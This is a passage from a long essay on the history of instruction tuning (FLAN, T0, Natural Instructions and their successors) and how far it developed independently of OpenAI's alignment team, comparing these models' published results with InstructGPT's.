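T0 started from an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, an older Google model with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. Unlike FLAN, T0 was a single model for all the tests. Its training left out four types of task: inference, working out what words refer to, completing sentences and telling apart the senses of a word. The team left out inference partly because most people can do it without being taught, so a model that follows instructions should be able to as well.

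T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from these four types, at about a sixteenth of its size. Sanh and colleagues reported the median score across all their prompts for each dataset rather than the best, so the comparison, if anything, understated T0's performance. They also tried 14 unusual tasks from BIG-bench, a public collection of difficult tests including logic puzzles and common misconceptions. At least one version of T0 beat all the ordinary language models that Google had trained for comparison on 13 of these tasks.

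The two datasets where T0 lost to GPT-3 were Winogrande and HellaSwag, and FLAN had lost on both too. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. When the team removed the instructions from HellaSwag, T0's median score rose from 34 to 58 percent, about the same as FLAN's. This supports the idea that instructions can hurt performance when the task is only to continue a text. Removing the instructions made little difference on Winogrande, so redundant instructions can't fully explain the losses.

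Training T0 on even one prompt per dataset gave a large improvement over the untuned model. Increasing this to an average of 5.7 prompts raised the median score on 8 of the 11 evaluation datasets and usually made the model less sensitive to wording, narrowing the spread between prompts on 7. Adding the reversed tasks, such as writing a question to fit an answer, helped further. Training on more datasets also raised the median, but did not reliably make the model less sensitive to wording.

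Sanh and colleagues then gave GPT-3 ten of their prompts for RTE. One, the same prompt used in the GPT-3 paper, scored 58.8 percent, below the published 63.5. The other nine had a median of 53 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing. A GPT-3 customer in 2021 therefore had to find the right wording to get good results. Supervised tuning seems to have removed much of this difficulty, although the comparison covers only one dataset.

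### Why small models gained in one project and lost in another

Tuning improved T0, although T0 was not much larger than the 8-billion-parameter model that tuning had harmed in Google's experiment. It also improved a 3-billion-parameter version that Sanh and colleagues trained. They offered two possible explanations for the difference from Google's result and left a full investigation to future work.

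One difference is how the models were trained before tuning. T5 was first trained to fill in words removed from a text, a method called masked language modelling, and then trained for a while on ordinary next-token prediction. Google's models were trained only on next-token prediction. Other research had repeatedly found that masked language modelling prepares a model for fine-tuning much more effectively.

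The other explanation is that T0's prompts were longer and more inventive than FLAN's. This could also explain why additional prompts helped T0 but hardly helped FLAN, since ten similar templates may teach a model little more than one does.

T0's results are some evidence against this second explanation as the main one. A single prompt per dataset was enough for a large gain at 11 billion parameters. The prompts came from a varied collection, so the model still saw many styles across the datasets, but the result suggests that the kind of base model mattered more.

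The two teams also measured improvement differently, which may explain part of the gap. Sanh and colleagues gave T0 and its base model identical prompts, written as instructions that a base model can't follow well. Wei and colleagues gave their base model prompts that suited it, which made it much harder for the tuned model to beat. This difference can't explain the whole gap, because T0 also beat GPT-3's published scores.

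In Natural Instructions, BART gained from instructions at 140 million parameters. This doesn't directly contradict FLAN, because Natural Instructions compared tuning with instructions to tuning without them. It did not show that the tuned BART did better on new tasks than an untuned BART would have.

The disagreement hardly matters for the companies that could have launched a chatbot, since most of their models were in the range where both teams got favourable results. It matters more for how many other groups could have developed the method. T0 shows that a research collaboration with a public base model and donated computing time could make instruction tuning work.

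### Whether the models understood the instructions

Webson and Pavlick doubted at the time that models read and follow instructions, even though high scores on new tasks suggest they do. Albert Webson was also a lead author of the T0 paper.

They reasoned that a person who understands instructions will do better with a clear one than with a misleading or irrelevant one. To test whether this holds for models, they wrote more than 30 templates for natural language inference. Some described the task properly. Some asked for a different task, such as judging whether the text was sports news. Others put an irrelevant remark between the premise and the hypothesis, such as that stock becomes too strong if bonito flakes boil for more than a few seconds. The last group added no text.

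In most of the experiments, the models also saw between 4 and 256 solved examples. With these examples, they learned as fast from irrelevant remarks as from proper instructions, and this was true of GPT-3 and T0 as well as much smaller models. The choice of answer words mattered far more. A misleading template with "yes" and "no" as the answers often worked much better than a proper one with "cat" and "dog", although a person could quickly learn to say "cat" for "yes".

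The tests without examples are closer to what a user does. Only T0 and its variants scored much above chance on these tests, and the larger versions were more sensitive to the instruction. The 3-billion-parameter version did about equally well with proper and misleading instructions. The 11-billion-parameter T0 did better with proper instructions than with irrelevant or extremely misleading ones. T0++, which was trained on more datasets, distinguished all the categories of instruction.

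Even T0++ did too well with the wrong instructions. When the template asked whether the text was grammatically correct, T0++ still got 78 percent of the inference questions right, the same share as with one of the proper templates. A model that judged grammar would have scored 52.7 percent, because every sentence in the dataset is grammatical. T0++ seems to have recognised each pair of sentences as an inference problem and answered that instead.

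Webson and Pavlick considered two defenses of the models. The first is that a model might understand the instruction but be too weak at inference to show it. This is plausible for base models given no examples, but the models reached good accuracy once they had some. The second is that a model might ignore its prompts. All the templates should then have worked equally well, but prompts with no added text did far worse.

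A third defence is that the models rely on superficial cues instead of judging inference, so no instruction could make much difference. Webson and Pavlick thought this was unlikely to be the full explanation, because their models did reasonably well on a dataset designed to expose such shortcuts. *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (2022) gives the idea more support. It reports that RoBERTa-large, an older model, did worse than chance when prompted with inference questions that lacked superficial cues. When two sentences shared many words, the model tended to answer that one followed from the other, even after a change that reversed the meaning. However, RoBERTa-large had no instruction tuning, so this is weak evidence about FLAN or T0.

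The T0 team, Sanh and colleagues, took no position on why prompts work. They claimed only that prompts are a natural format for training on many tasks and that this training helps on new ones. The results of Mishra and colleagues are harder to reconcile with a strong version of the doubt, because a definition raised BART's score on classification from 7 to 50. Webson and Pavlick pointed out that Mishra and colleagues counted worked examples as part of the instructions, but the gain from the definition didn't depend on examples. Instructions probably matter more when the model can't guess the task from the input, and a model that sees two sentences side by side can fairly easily guess that the task is inference.

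The criticism also rested on an assumption about people, which the critics later tested. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave similar prompts to crowdworkers. Each person's first question was the test, so nobody could learn the task from earlier ones. For the misleading prompts, the researchers picked sentence pairs where the instruction and the inference task required opposite answers, so each answer showed which of the two the person was doing.

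People responded to irrelevant prompts much as the models did. When the two sentences were separated by a remark that inflections are annoying and that Middle English had thankfully got rid of most of them, people answered 79 percent of the inference questions correctly and T0++ answered 83 percent. Without other instructions, people apparently assume that they should judge whether one sentence follows from the other. This part of the original criticism was therefore mistaken, and Webson and colleagues accepted that the models' behaviour with irrelevant prompts is probably more a virtue than a fault.

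The results supported the other part. When the instruction asked for a different task, people did that task, but T0++ and Flan-T5, a later instruction-tuned model from Google, tended to continue doing natural language inference. When asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people always answered that question, while T0++ always answered as if it had been asked about inference.

This weakens T0's scores as evidence of steerability. A model can score well on a new type of task by doing what the input normally calls for, but a user may want something else done with the same text. GPT-4 responded to the misleading prompts more like people did overall, although its results varied widely and it made the same mistake as T0++ on the question about meaning. Webson and colleagues thought that more pretraining compute, better tuning data and RLHF might together explain the improvement, but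 OpenAI had published too little about GPT-4 for them to tell.

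## How independent these projects were of AI safety teams

Natural Instructions, FLAN and T0 are good evidence of what would have happened without safety researchers only if their makers did not get the idea from those researchers. That is in some doubt, because OpenAI's alignment team had an instruction-following version of GPT-3 on the company's API in January 2021, before any of the three projects published. The papers point instead to research on training one model to do many language tasks, which goes back to at least 2018. But at least two of the three teams knew of OpenAI's product by the time their papers came out.

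### Earlier research on multitask models

A model can't easily learn many tasks at once unless they share a format, since one task may call for a label and another for a paragraph. In 2018, Bryan McCann and colleagues at Salesforce addressed this with decaNLP, turning ten tasks into questions about a passage and training a single model on all of them. Wei and colleagues considered these questions similar to FLAN's instructions. They also noted that the decaNLP model had no pretraining on unlabelled text, and that McCann's team reported zero-shot results only on new sources of text, such as Amazon and Yelp reviews, not on new types of task.

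The T0 team built on Google's pretrained T5 model, which treats every task as reading one text and writing another. Sanh and colleagues pointed out that this format makes prompts particularly useful for multitask learning. FLAN used T5's rule for mixing large and small datasets.

UnifiedQA (2020), from the Allen Institute for AI and its collaborators, put 20 question-answering datasets into one fixed layout of question, answer choices and context. This worked for question answering, but Sanh and colleagues observed that models trained on a single layout typically fail on new prompts and on tasks that don't fit the layout. Daniel Khashabi and Hannaneh Hajishirzi, who worked on UnifiedQA, later co-wrote Natural Instructions, which replaced the fixed layout with written instructions.

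The Turking Test, which Avia Efrat and Omer Levy published in October 2020, tested whether a language model could follow the kind of instructions that crowdworkers receive. They used an untuned GPT-2, OpenAI's smaller predecessor to GPT-3. It did badly on every task, from returning the *n*th word of a sentence (FLAN later failed at much the same request) to writing new examples for a reading comprehension dataset.

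This failure led fairly directly to the Natural Instructions dataset. Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues wrote in their 2021 paper, originally titled *Natural-Instructions*, that the Turking Test had inspired the dataset. Efrat and Levy had used three datasets and left the crowdworkers' instructions whole. Mishra and colleagues called it a "pleasant surprise" that instructions now helped, and guessed that the difference came from using smaller tasks and more of them.

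By the spring of 2021, several groups had developed almost the same method. In April, days before Natural Instructions was published, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues reported tuning a pretrained 770-million-parameter T5 on 43 tasks phrased as yes-or-no questions and testing it on new tasks without examples. The same month, Qinyuan Ye and colleagues reported that training BART on many tasks made it better at learning a new task from a few examples. Zhong and colleagues had already done most of what FLAN did later. Wei and colleagues, who developed FLAN, described their contribution relative to that earlier work as a much larger model and a much wider range of tasks.

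FLAN and T0 look like the next step in an established line of research. UnifiedQA and the Turking Test both came out before OpenAI offered its instruction-following model, so that model can't have prompted them.

### Who proposed the work, and why

When the teams explained their reasons for the work, they hardly mentioned safety, in the sense of keeping AI systems from acting against people's intentions. Mishra and colleagues wanted to revive computer scientist John McCarthy's idea, from around 1960, of a machine that would take instructions and use them in its decisions. They also complained that a model trained for one task can't do another. Wei and colleagues noted that GPT-3 did much worse without worked examples, and said that fixing this would bring language models to "a broader audience". OpenAI researchers had suggested that language models learn tasks implicitly from their training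 text, and Sanh and colleagues, the T0 team, wanted to know whether explicit teaching could produce the same ability in a smaller model.

Google's paper comes closest to a safety motive in its suggestions for future work. Wei and colleagues wrote that instruction tuning might also improve a model's behaviour on bias and fairness, and cited Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison of OpenAI, who had tuned GPT-3 on a small set of carefully written answers. So they knew of this OpenAI work, but treated it as a possible application of their method.

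According to the contribution notes, Maarten Bosma conceived FLAN and wrote the first version, and Kelvin Guu proposed testing it on whole clusters of unseen tasks. The team also thanked Daniel De Freitas for "helping initiate the project", for advice and for computing resources. De Freitas had helped pretrain the base model that FLAN shared with the dialogue system LaMDA. FLAN's closest tie within Google was therefore to people building conversational models. This mildly supports Christiano's view that commercial developers would have developed a chatbot on their own, although we can't tell from the acknowledgment what De Freitas hoped to get from the project.

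Colin Raffel, the lead author of T5, proposed the research behind T0 and trained the models. T0 was part of BigScience, a project to study large language models in public, outside the big technology companies. BigScience began with Thomas Wolf at the AI company Hugging Face and grew to 600 researchers from more than 250 institutions. Leo Gao, who has written about AI alignment, was one of T0's many co-authors, but this doesn't show that he shaped the project, because BigScience offered authorship to anyone in the working group who contributed prompts for at least three datasets.

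The acknowledgements in the three papers don't name anybody from a safety team. Mishra and colleagues thanked OpenAI for access to GPT-3, which they needed for a comparison, but their main result concerned BART and didn't depend on GPT-3. American defence and science agencies and the Paul G. Allen Foundation funded their work. BigScience trained T0 on computers donated by Google and ran its evaluations on a French public supercomputer.

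The teams were less independent of one another than of AI safety teams. Although FLAN and T0 were concurrent, the three projects should not be counted as three separate discoveries. The T0 team thanked Zhong for early discussions. The FLAN team thanked Ellie Pavlick, who was working with T0's Albert Webson, for advice on the study's design. Adam Roberts and Noam Shazeer, who had built T5 with Raffel, helped debug some of the FLAN models. Both teams cited Natural Instructions as earlier work.

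Papers are an imperfect guide to where ideas come from. Researchers choose whom to thank, have reasons to present their work as original, and can pick up an idea from a product or a conversation without remembering it. The acknowledgements make it unlikely that these projects borrowed directly from safety teams, but they can't rule out this kind of informal influence.

### OpenAI's earlier product

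In a statement quoted by the technology site The Internet of All Things, OpenAI said it had trained InstructGPT on prompts that customers sent to an earlier version "deployed in January 2021". The statement doesn't name that version, but it was almost certainly davinci-instruct-beta, the first instruction-following GPT-3 on the API. That model was still available in 2023, when OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* listed it for retirement.

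The models OpenAI sold as the Instruct Series came out of safety work. When OpenAI made them the default in January 2022, it credited "techniques developed through our alignment research". An update reproduced in Weights & Biases' *New Versions of GPT-3 and Codex via the OpenAI API* attributes the change to the same research.

In the first version of the FLAN paper, from September 2021, Wei and colleagues described OpenAI's Instruct Series as a beta product whose goals appeared similar to their own. They said that OpenAI had not released a research paper and that they were relying on examples from its website. The revised version mentions InstructGPT, but this is weaker evidence of early awareness because OpenAI had published a paper by then. The first version of the T0 paper, from October 2021, also discussed the Instruct Series and explained why the team had not compared T0 with it. The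 T0 team used the base model, davinci, for its tests of GPT-3.

Natural Instructions is a less clear case. The original version, from April 2021, seems to have tested the base davinci model and does not discuss the Instruct Series. A later version, which cites papers from 2022, lists the model as davinci-instruct. Either way, the Allen Institute's team used GPT-3 only for comparison and took no training data from it.

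Two of the teams knew that OpenAI was selling a similar product, and the third probably found out later. None of them could have copied the method from the product, because OpenAI did not describe its training in a paper until March 2022, fourteen months after the launch. But an outsider in 2021 could learn that a large language model can be made to follow instructions and that OpenAI expected customers to want this. That knowledge might have helped a researcher justify a project to a manager, and it would not have been available without the safety team.

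I doubt the launch had much influence on the April 2021 papers, which appeared only three months later and built on work older than the product. Influence on FLAN is more plausible, since it came eight months after the launch, but by then Zhong and colleagues had published a smaller version of the same experiment.

All three teams owed OpenAI much more for GPT-3 itself. It had drawn attention to prompts as a way of giving a model a task, and the teams measured their results against it. Jeffrey Wu and Daniel Ziegler, who also worked on training language models with human feedback, co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, as did Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Without the people at OpenAI who were motivated by safety, GPT-3 might have come later, and so might some of the interest in instructions. This fits Christiano's concession about safety-minded people who helped to train language models.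 If only the work on human feedback had been missing, GPT-3 would still have existed.

FLAN and T0 also influenced OpenAI's work. Ouyang and colleagues cited both in the InstructGPT paper and tuned copies of GPT-3 on their data for comparison. OpenAI can't have taken the original idea from either project, because its first instruction-following model was on its API months before they appeared. OpenAI and the other groups apparently arrived at supervised tuning on instructions separately. OpenAI wanted to serve its customers' requests, while the others wanted to make models generalise across research tasks.

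### Projects that came after InstructGPT

Projects from late 2022 onwards are weaker evidence of independence, but not all for the same reason. Self-Instruct, published in December 2022 by a group that included Mishra, Khashabi and Hajishirzi, used the untuned GPT-3 to write new instructions and answers, starting from 175 tasks written by people. The group then tuned GPT-3 on the results. Self-Instruct therefore depended on OpenAI's base model but not on the alignment team's training.

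Some similar projects did depend on that training. Unnatural Instructions, also from December 2022, generated its data with text-davinci-002. In March 2023, Stanford researchers made Alpaca by tuning a small Meta model on 52,000 examples produced by text-davinci-003. Alpaca was trained without reinforcement learning, but the answers it learned from came from a model that had been through RLHF, so its quality doesn't show what people could have built if nobody had used RLHF.

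Self-Instruct avoids this problem, but its developers had read the InstructGPT paper and compared their model with OpenAI's, so they knew what they were aiming for and that it was achievable. Their central idea may still have been independent, because Wei and colleagues had suggested in 2021 that researchers might generate more instruction-tuning tasks "in a self-supervised fashion". Self-Instruct is better evidence that a laboratory could produce instruction data cheaply than that anyone would have thought to do so without OpenAI's example.

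### How much simultaneous discovery can prove

When several groups find the same thing at about the same time, removing one of them should not delay it by much. A simple model shows how this depends on the number of groups. Suppose $n$ groups work independently, and each has a constant chance per month of making the discovery, so that any one of them alone would need $m$ months on average. The expected wait for the first discovery, and the extra wait if one group disappears, are

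$$T_n = \frac{m}{n}, \qquad T_{n-1} - T_n = \frac{m}{n(n-1)}$$

With four groups that would each need an average of 12 months, the first discovery takes three months on average, and removing a group adds one month. With two groups, it takes six months, and removing one adds another six. This calculation doesn't apply if the other groups only began because they had seen the first group's product, and the delay could then be much longer.

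The real numbers are unknown, and the groups shared T5, GPT-3 and many conversations. But the cluster of papers in April 2021 makes it unlikely that instruction tuning, as a research method, depended on OpenAI's alignment team. Natural Instructions also came out eleven months before the InstructGPT paper, so researchers elsewhere could have read about the method even if OpenAI had never worked on it.

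Instruction tuning was not especially difficult to carry out. Sanh and colleagues thought that dozens of organisations could replicate T0 and that the main obstacle was money. A single training run took 27 hours on Google's chips.

The argument is much less useful for the step that brought OpenAI closer to a usable assistant, which was to collect requests from users and pay people to write good answers. None of the three teams did this. Wei and colleagues considered building a large set of tasks from scratch, but judged that it would be "resource-intensive" and reused public datasets instead. For future work they proposed more tasks, other languages and the study of bias, but not collecting users' requests. These projects therefore provide no example of a group other than OpenAI taking this step, and the formula can't be used to estimate how long it would have taken without OpenAI.

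The fact that these teams did not take this step is only weak evidence that others would not have taken it. The teams were writing research papers, had no customers for a language model, and could score their results against existing answers. A company trying to sell a language model would have had more reason to pay for new data.

The projects also don't satisfy Habryka's request for RLHF teams outside Christiano's influence. Google and BigScience were nearly independent of him, but they developed supervised instruction tuning instead of RLHF. Whether it could have replaced OpenAI's method depends on how well models tuned on research datasets handled people's actual requests.

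## How multitask-tuned models did on academic tasks and on users' requests

OpenAI ran the most direct test of whether the FLAN and T0 data could have replaced its own. For the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues tuned one copy of GPT-3 on the FLAN data and another on the T0 data, then asked labellers to compare them with models trained on OpenAI's demonstrations and rankings. The labellers clearly preferred OpenAI's models. Multitask-tuned models did much better on research benchmarks, where one beat an instruction-following model that OpenAI was selling.

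### OpenAI's comparison

All the models started from the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, so differences between them come from the tuning. One copy was tuned on the FLAN dataset and another on the T0 dataset, each with about a million examples. The comparison therefore tested the two datasets, not the models that Google and BigScience had built.

The test prompts came from API customers whose requests OpenAI had kept out of training. Ouyang and colleagues used the supervised model, trained on demonstrations alone, as the baseline because it performed near the middle of the models tested. The table gives the published results.

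| Version of the 175B GPT-3 | How often labellers preferred it to the SFT baseline | How often they preferred InstructGPT to it |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | – | 85% |
| Untuned, with a well-chosen prefix | – | 71% |
| Tuned on T0 data | 26.8% | 79% |
| Tuned on FLAN data | 29.8% | 78% |
| Tuned on demonstrations (the SFT baseline) | – | 73.4% |
| InstructGPT | 73.4% | – |

The margin of error is two points for comparisons with the SFT baseline and three or four points for the rest.

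The FLAN and T0 copies lost seven out of ten comparisons with the SFT baseline, so they were a good deal worse, though the paper's introduction calls them "slightly worse". The baseline had also learned from far less data than the copies. OpenAI trained it on about 13,000 prompts, which comes to only about 200,000 training examples even counting all 16 passes through them.

On these customers' requests, the copies of GPT-3 tuned on FLAN and T0 did better than untuned GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with a good prefix. Tuning on a million examples from research datasets therefore helped about as much as an hour of prompt writing by each of two researchers, though the tuned models didn't need the prefix.

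### Dividing the gap between data and reinforcement learning

Unlike the FLAN copy, InstructGPT was trained first on demonstrations instead of research datasets, and then with reinforcement learning. The arithmetic below uses the published win rates to estimate roughly how much each step contributed, a calculation that Ouyang and colleagues did not make.

Win rates can't be added or subtracted directly, because they run out at 100 percent. Log-odds avoid this problem, and OpenAI's reward model uses the same scale. If a model wins a share $p$ of its comparisons with the SFT baseline, its score is

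$$s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the baseline itself has a score of zero. For the FLAN copy and InstructGPT this gives

$$s_{\text{FLAN}} = \ln\frac{0.298}{0.702} = -0.857, \qquad s_{\text{InstructGPT}} = \ln\frac{0.734}{0.266} = 1.015$$

The gap between the model tuned on FLAN data and InstructGPT is 1.872. About 46 percent of it separates the FLAN model from the model tuned on demonstrations, and the other 54 percent or so separates that model from InstructGPT. If T0, which scored −1.005, is used in place of FLAN, the two parts are almost equal.

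There is a way to check this. If the scores were exact, they would predict how often InstructGPT beats the FLAN copy when labellers compare the two directly:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.872}} = 0.87$$

The observed win rate was 78 percent, which is well outside the margin of error and corresponds to a gap of only 1.27. The two steps together overshoot that gap by almost half, and the arithmetic doesn't show which step is too large. Demonstrations account for about 68 percent of the 1.27 gap if the first step is 0.857, but about 20 percent if the second is 1.015. "Roughly half each" is a reasonable summary, but only as the middle of a wide range.

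These log-odds probably don't add up because no single number can describe a model on every kind of request. The FLAN copy may have been nearly as good as InstructGPT at classifying text and far worse at writing stories, and averages over such a mixture needn't be consistent with each other. The same problem appears elsewhere in the table, where InstructGPT beat GPT-3 with a prefix about as often as it beat the SFT baseline, although Ouyang and colleagues ranked the SFT baseline above GPT-3 with a prefix.

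Without the technique, OpenAI would have lost only the second step, but without the safety researchers it could have lost both, unless somebody else had paid for demonstrations. Besides reinforcement learning, the second step uses human rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. A laboratory without PPO could have used those rankings in another way, such as FeedME, and might have recovered some of the loss.

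### What customers asked for

Ouyang and colleagues explained the result mainly by what people wanted from the model. Their contractors sorted customers' prompts by use:

| Use | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Open-ended generation | 45.6% |
| Answering questions from general knowledge | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarising | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
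| Other | 3.5% |
| Answering questions about a supplied text | 2.6% |
| Extracting information | 1.9% |

Generation and brainstorming make up about 57 percent of these prompts, while classification and both kinds of question answering make up about 18 percent. In research datasets, the balance is closer to the reverse. Researchers prefer tasks that a computer can score, and labels and short answers are easy to score. One of OpenAI's illustrative prompts is a request for five ideas on how to regain enthusiasm for a career, which has no single correct answer that a dataset could contain. Natural language inference, a major test for both FLAN and T0, is not a category in the list.

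Second, Ouyang and colleagues thought public datasets couldn't easily include a very wide range of inputs, at least of the kinds users care about. FLAN had 62 datasets, but each contained thousands of examples of the same task.

Reinforcement learning on customers' prompts, by contrast, made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 at several academic tasks, including two reading comprehension datasets (SQuAD and DROP), HellaSwag, and translation from French to English. Mixing in ordinary pretraining text improved the results on all four, and the model then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still did worse on the other three. Ouyang and colleagues thought that the broadest instruction-following model would combine academic datasets with customers' prompts.

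### How fair the test was

OpenAI had a stake in the outcome and chose the prompts, the labellers and the training settings. Some of these choices could have put FLAN and T0 at a disadvantage, although not all of them did.

The prompts are the most serious problem. Customers had mostly typed them into earlier InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained on demonstrations. People learn what a model is good at and ask it for more of that, so the prompts may have suited models trained in the same way. For most of the project, OpenAI also picked its customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which biased the group towards the employees' networks. Ouyang and colleagues recognised that the prompts probably disadvantaged GPT-3, so they repeated the evaluation on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results hardly changed. But that check compared InstructGPT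 with GPT-3, and the published comparison with FLAN and T0 uses the InstructGPT prompts.

Labeller bias is a smaller concern. Some of the people who judged the outputs had also helped produce the training data, and may have preferred answers that resembled their own. OpenAI therefore hired a separate group who had produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. This group could still have shared OpenAI's idea of a good answer, since they worked from its instructions.

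Ouyang and colleagues also used OpenAI's reward model to decide which checkpoint, or version saved during training, of each model to test. They kept the FLAN and T0 checkpoints with the highest reward-model scores, and selected OpenAI's SFT baseline the same way. This probably helped FLAN and T0, because the reward model predicts what OpenAI's labellers like, so its scores were a better guide to pleasing them than accuracy on research tasks would have been. The FLAN and T0 copies therefore benefited slightly from human feedback, and a laboratory without human comparison data could not have selected checkpoints this way.

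None of this seems likely to raise a win rate from 30 percent to 50 percent, but the size of the gap does depend on the requests that one company received in the early days of its product.

### Beating OpenAI's model on research tasks

The Natural Instructions team reported the opposite result a few months later. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) expanded the original 61 tasks to 1,616, with help from 88 contributors. The tasks cover 76 types and 55 languages. The team tuned an 11-billion-parameter T5 on them to make Tk-Instruct, holding out 12 task types for testing.

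On 119 unseen tasks in English, the average ROUGE-L scores (which measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference) were:

| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the answer from a worked example | – | 28.5 |
| T5, untuned | 11 billion | 30.2 |
| T0 | 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3, untuned | 175 billion | 45.0 |
| "InstructGPT" | 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 62.0 |
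| T5 trained on the test tasks themselves | 11 billion | 74.3 |

Tk-Instruct beat OpenAI's model by almost ten points, though it was a sixteenth of the size. On a sample of 60 tasks, crowdworkers judged Tk-Instruct's answers at least as good as the reference answers 77 percent of the time.

However, the InstructGPT model in this comparison was text-davinci-001. Wang and colleagues wrote that it was trained with reinforcement learning, but OpenAI's later list of its models puts it among those trained with FeedME. Tk-Instruct therefore beat a model that had learned from human feedback in the broad sense, but apparently not through PPO. To save money, the team also tested OpenAI's models on only 20 examples per task, compared with up to 100 for the others.

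The benchmark also suits Tk-Instruct because each task's prompt contained a definition and two worked examples, the format the model was trained on. Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *OPT-IML*, later tested the model on three of the benchmark's categories with different numbers of examples. It averaged 65.3 with two examples, 58.4 with five and 46.1 with none, which is the usual case when someone types a request into a chatbot.

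The scoring also favours short answers. Suppose the reference answer is "Yes" and a model replies "Yes, the second sentence follows". The usual version of ROUGE-L gives this reply 33 out of 100 because four of its five words don't match, but a labeller would probably like it at least as well as "Yes". The two examples in the prompt would have discouraged InstructGPT from answering like this, though perhaps not every time. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their tasks lean towards short responses, but also found that human judgements gave much the same ranking of the models as ROUGE-L.

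T0 had matched or beaten GPT-3 on most of BigScience's held-out datasets, but in this table it scored only two points higher than untuned T5 and not far above copying an example. Wang and colleagues suspected that T0 had learned from instructions in a very different style. If so, T0 could follow new instructions mainly when they were written like its training prompts. OpenAI's customers wrote in yet another style, one that InstructGPT had been trained on, so InstructGPT had the same kind of advantage on their requests that Tk-Instruct had on its own benchmark.

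### Flan-PaLM, Flan-T5 and the push for more tasks

In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, Google published the successors to FLAN. They included Flan-T5, which anyone could download, and Flan-PaLM, based on the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. Google expanded the training data from 62 datasets to 1,836 tasks, largely by merging the FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions collections and adding some data on reasoning, dialogue and programming. Google Research's *Better Language Models Without Massive Compute* presented the method as a way to greatly improve existing models.

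Iyer and colleagues collected scores for these models on two difficult benchmarks and added their own model, OPT-IML. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school to professional level. BIG-Bench Hard contains 23 tasks on which PaLM had done worse than human raters. The prompts included five worked examples for MMLU and three for BIG-Bench Hard.

| Base model | MMLU, before and after tuning | BIG-Bench Hard, before and after tuning |
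|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion | 25.9 → 54.9 | 29.5 → 45.3 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 55.1 → 59.6 | 37.4 → 47.5 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 71.3 → 73.5 | 49.1 → 57.9 |
| OPT, 175 billion | 34.2 → 47.1 | 30.2 → 35.7 |

The first three rows show Google's tuning and the last shows Meta's. (For the largest Flan-PaLM, The Decoder's *Fine-tuning with instructions* quotes a higher MMLU score from Google's paper, 75.2 percent.) On BIG-Bench Hard, the largest Flan-PaLM also beat text-davinci-002 (48.6) and text-davinci-003 (50.9). In October 2022, then, Google had a model that could compete with OpenAI's best on tests of reasoning. PaLM was already at about that level before tuning, so a good part of the performance came from the base model.

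By this time, adding more tasks was helping less. According to The Decoder, Flan models improved a lot with the first 282 tasks but only a little more with all 1,836. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, found that performance on held-out tasks kept improving with the logarithm of the number of tasks, for all but the smallest T5. The two findings are compatible because going from one task to 282 takes about eight doublings, while going from 282 to 1,836 takes fewer than three. If each doubling helps equally, the last 1,500 or so tasks should add much less than the first 282.

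Longpre and colleagues also showed that the arrangement of the tuning data affected results even when the base model stayed the same. They tuned a 3-billion-parameter T5 on several of the public collections and tested it on MMLU without worked examples. It scored 35.6 after Super-NaturalInstructions, 41.4 after the original FLAN data, 46.1 after an expanded version of T0's data, and 50.3 after the new Flan collection. One easy improvement was to mix training prompts with and without worked examples. Including examples in as few as five percent of the prompts made the model noticeably better at requests without any.

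In January 2023, Longpre and colleagues, a Google team at the centre of this research, thought the benefits of multitask tuning carried over to some extent to open-ended requests, which matter most for chat. They cited the Flan-PaLM paper as evidence that instruction tuning by itself shows "great promise" in producing open-ended answers that people prefer. This is consistent with OpenAI's result, because a model can improve on its base model and still lose to one trained on demonstrations, as GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN did. Longpre and colleagues also considered it an open question how far one could get without paying people to write or rate answers, and they did not claim that multitask tuning could replace OpenAI's human data.

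### Why Meta left out dialogue

Meta's OPT-IML, from December 2022, used even more tasks, 1,991 from eight collections. Its base model, OPT, has the same maximum size as GPT-3 and performs similarly on standard tests.

StoryCloze is a dataset in which the model chooses the right ending for a story. When Iyer and colleagues used prompts that researchers had carefully refined for GPT-3, tuning raised the largest model's score from 82.9 to 83.3 percent. When they averaged over a varied set of ordinary prompts, tuning raised it from 57.0 to 95.0 percent. The base model could already choose most of the right endings if given the right prompt, and tuning largely removed the need to find that prompt. Similarly, OpenAI's labellers had rated the FLAN copy about level with GPT-3 plus a good prefix. Needing less careful prompting is valuable to a user, but it is different from learning to write a good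 letter or list of ideas.

In one experiment, Iyer and colleagues added about 320,000 dialogues to the training mixture of their 30-billion-parameter model, making up just 0.5 percent of it. Average performance without worked examples fell from 46.0 to 44.8, while performance with five examples stayed the same. Most of the loss came from a few tasks, such as word analogies, which fell from 17.2 to 10.4. These tasks require a single word or a phrase in a fixed format, and the model had become worse at keeping to it. They therefore left the dialogues out of the final model.

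This decision made sense for a team that wanted high benchmark scores, but not for one that wanted a chatbot. It suggests that the research projects were heading in a different direction from OpenAI, not just trailing it by a year or so. Their tests rewarded terse answers in a fixed format, and the teams chose training data to suit those tests. Christiano's argument depends on a company noticing that its model disappoints users and buying better data in response, but a team that measures success by MMLU wouldn't notice the problem.

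The dialogues came from other research at Meta, so some people at the company were interested in chat. That research had different goals from instruction tuning, and the instruction-tuning team had a reason to keep the two apart.

### One base model and many kinds of data

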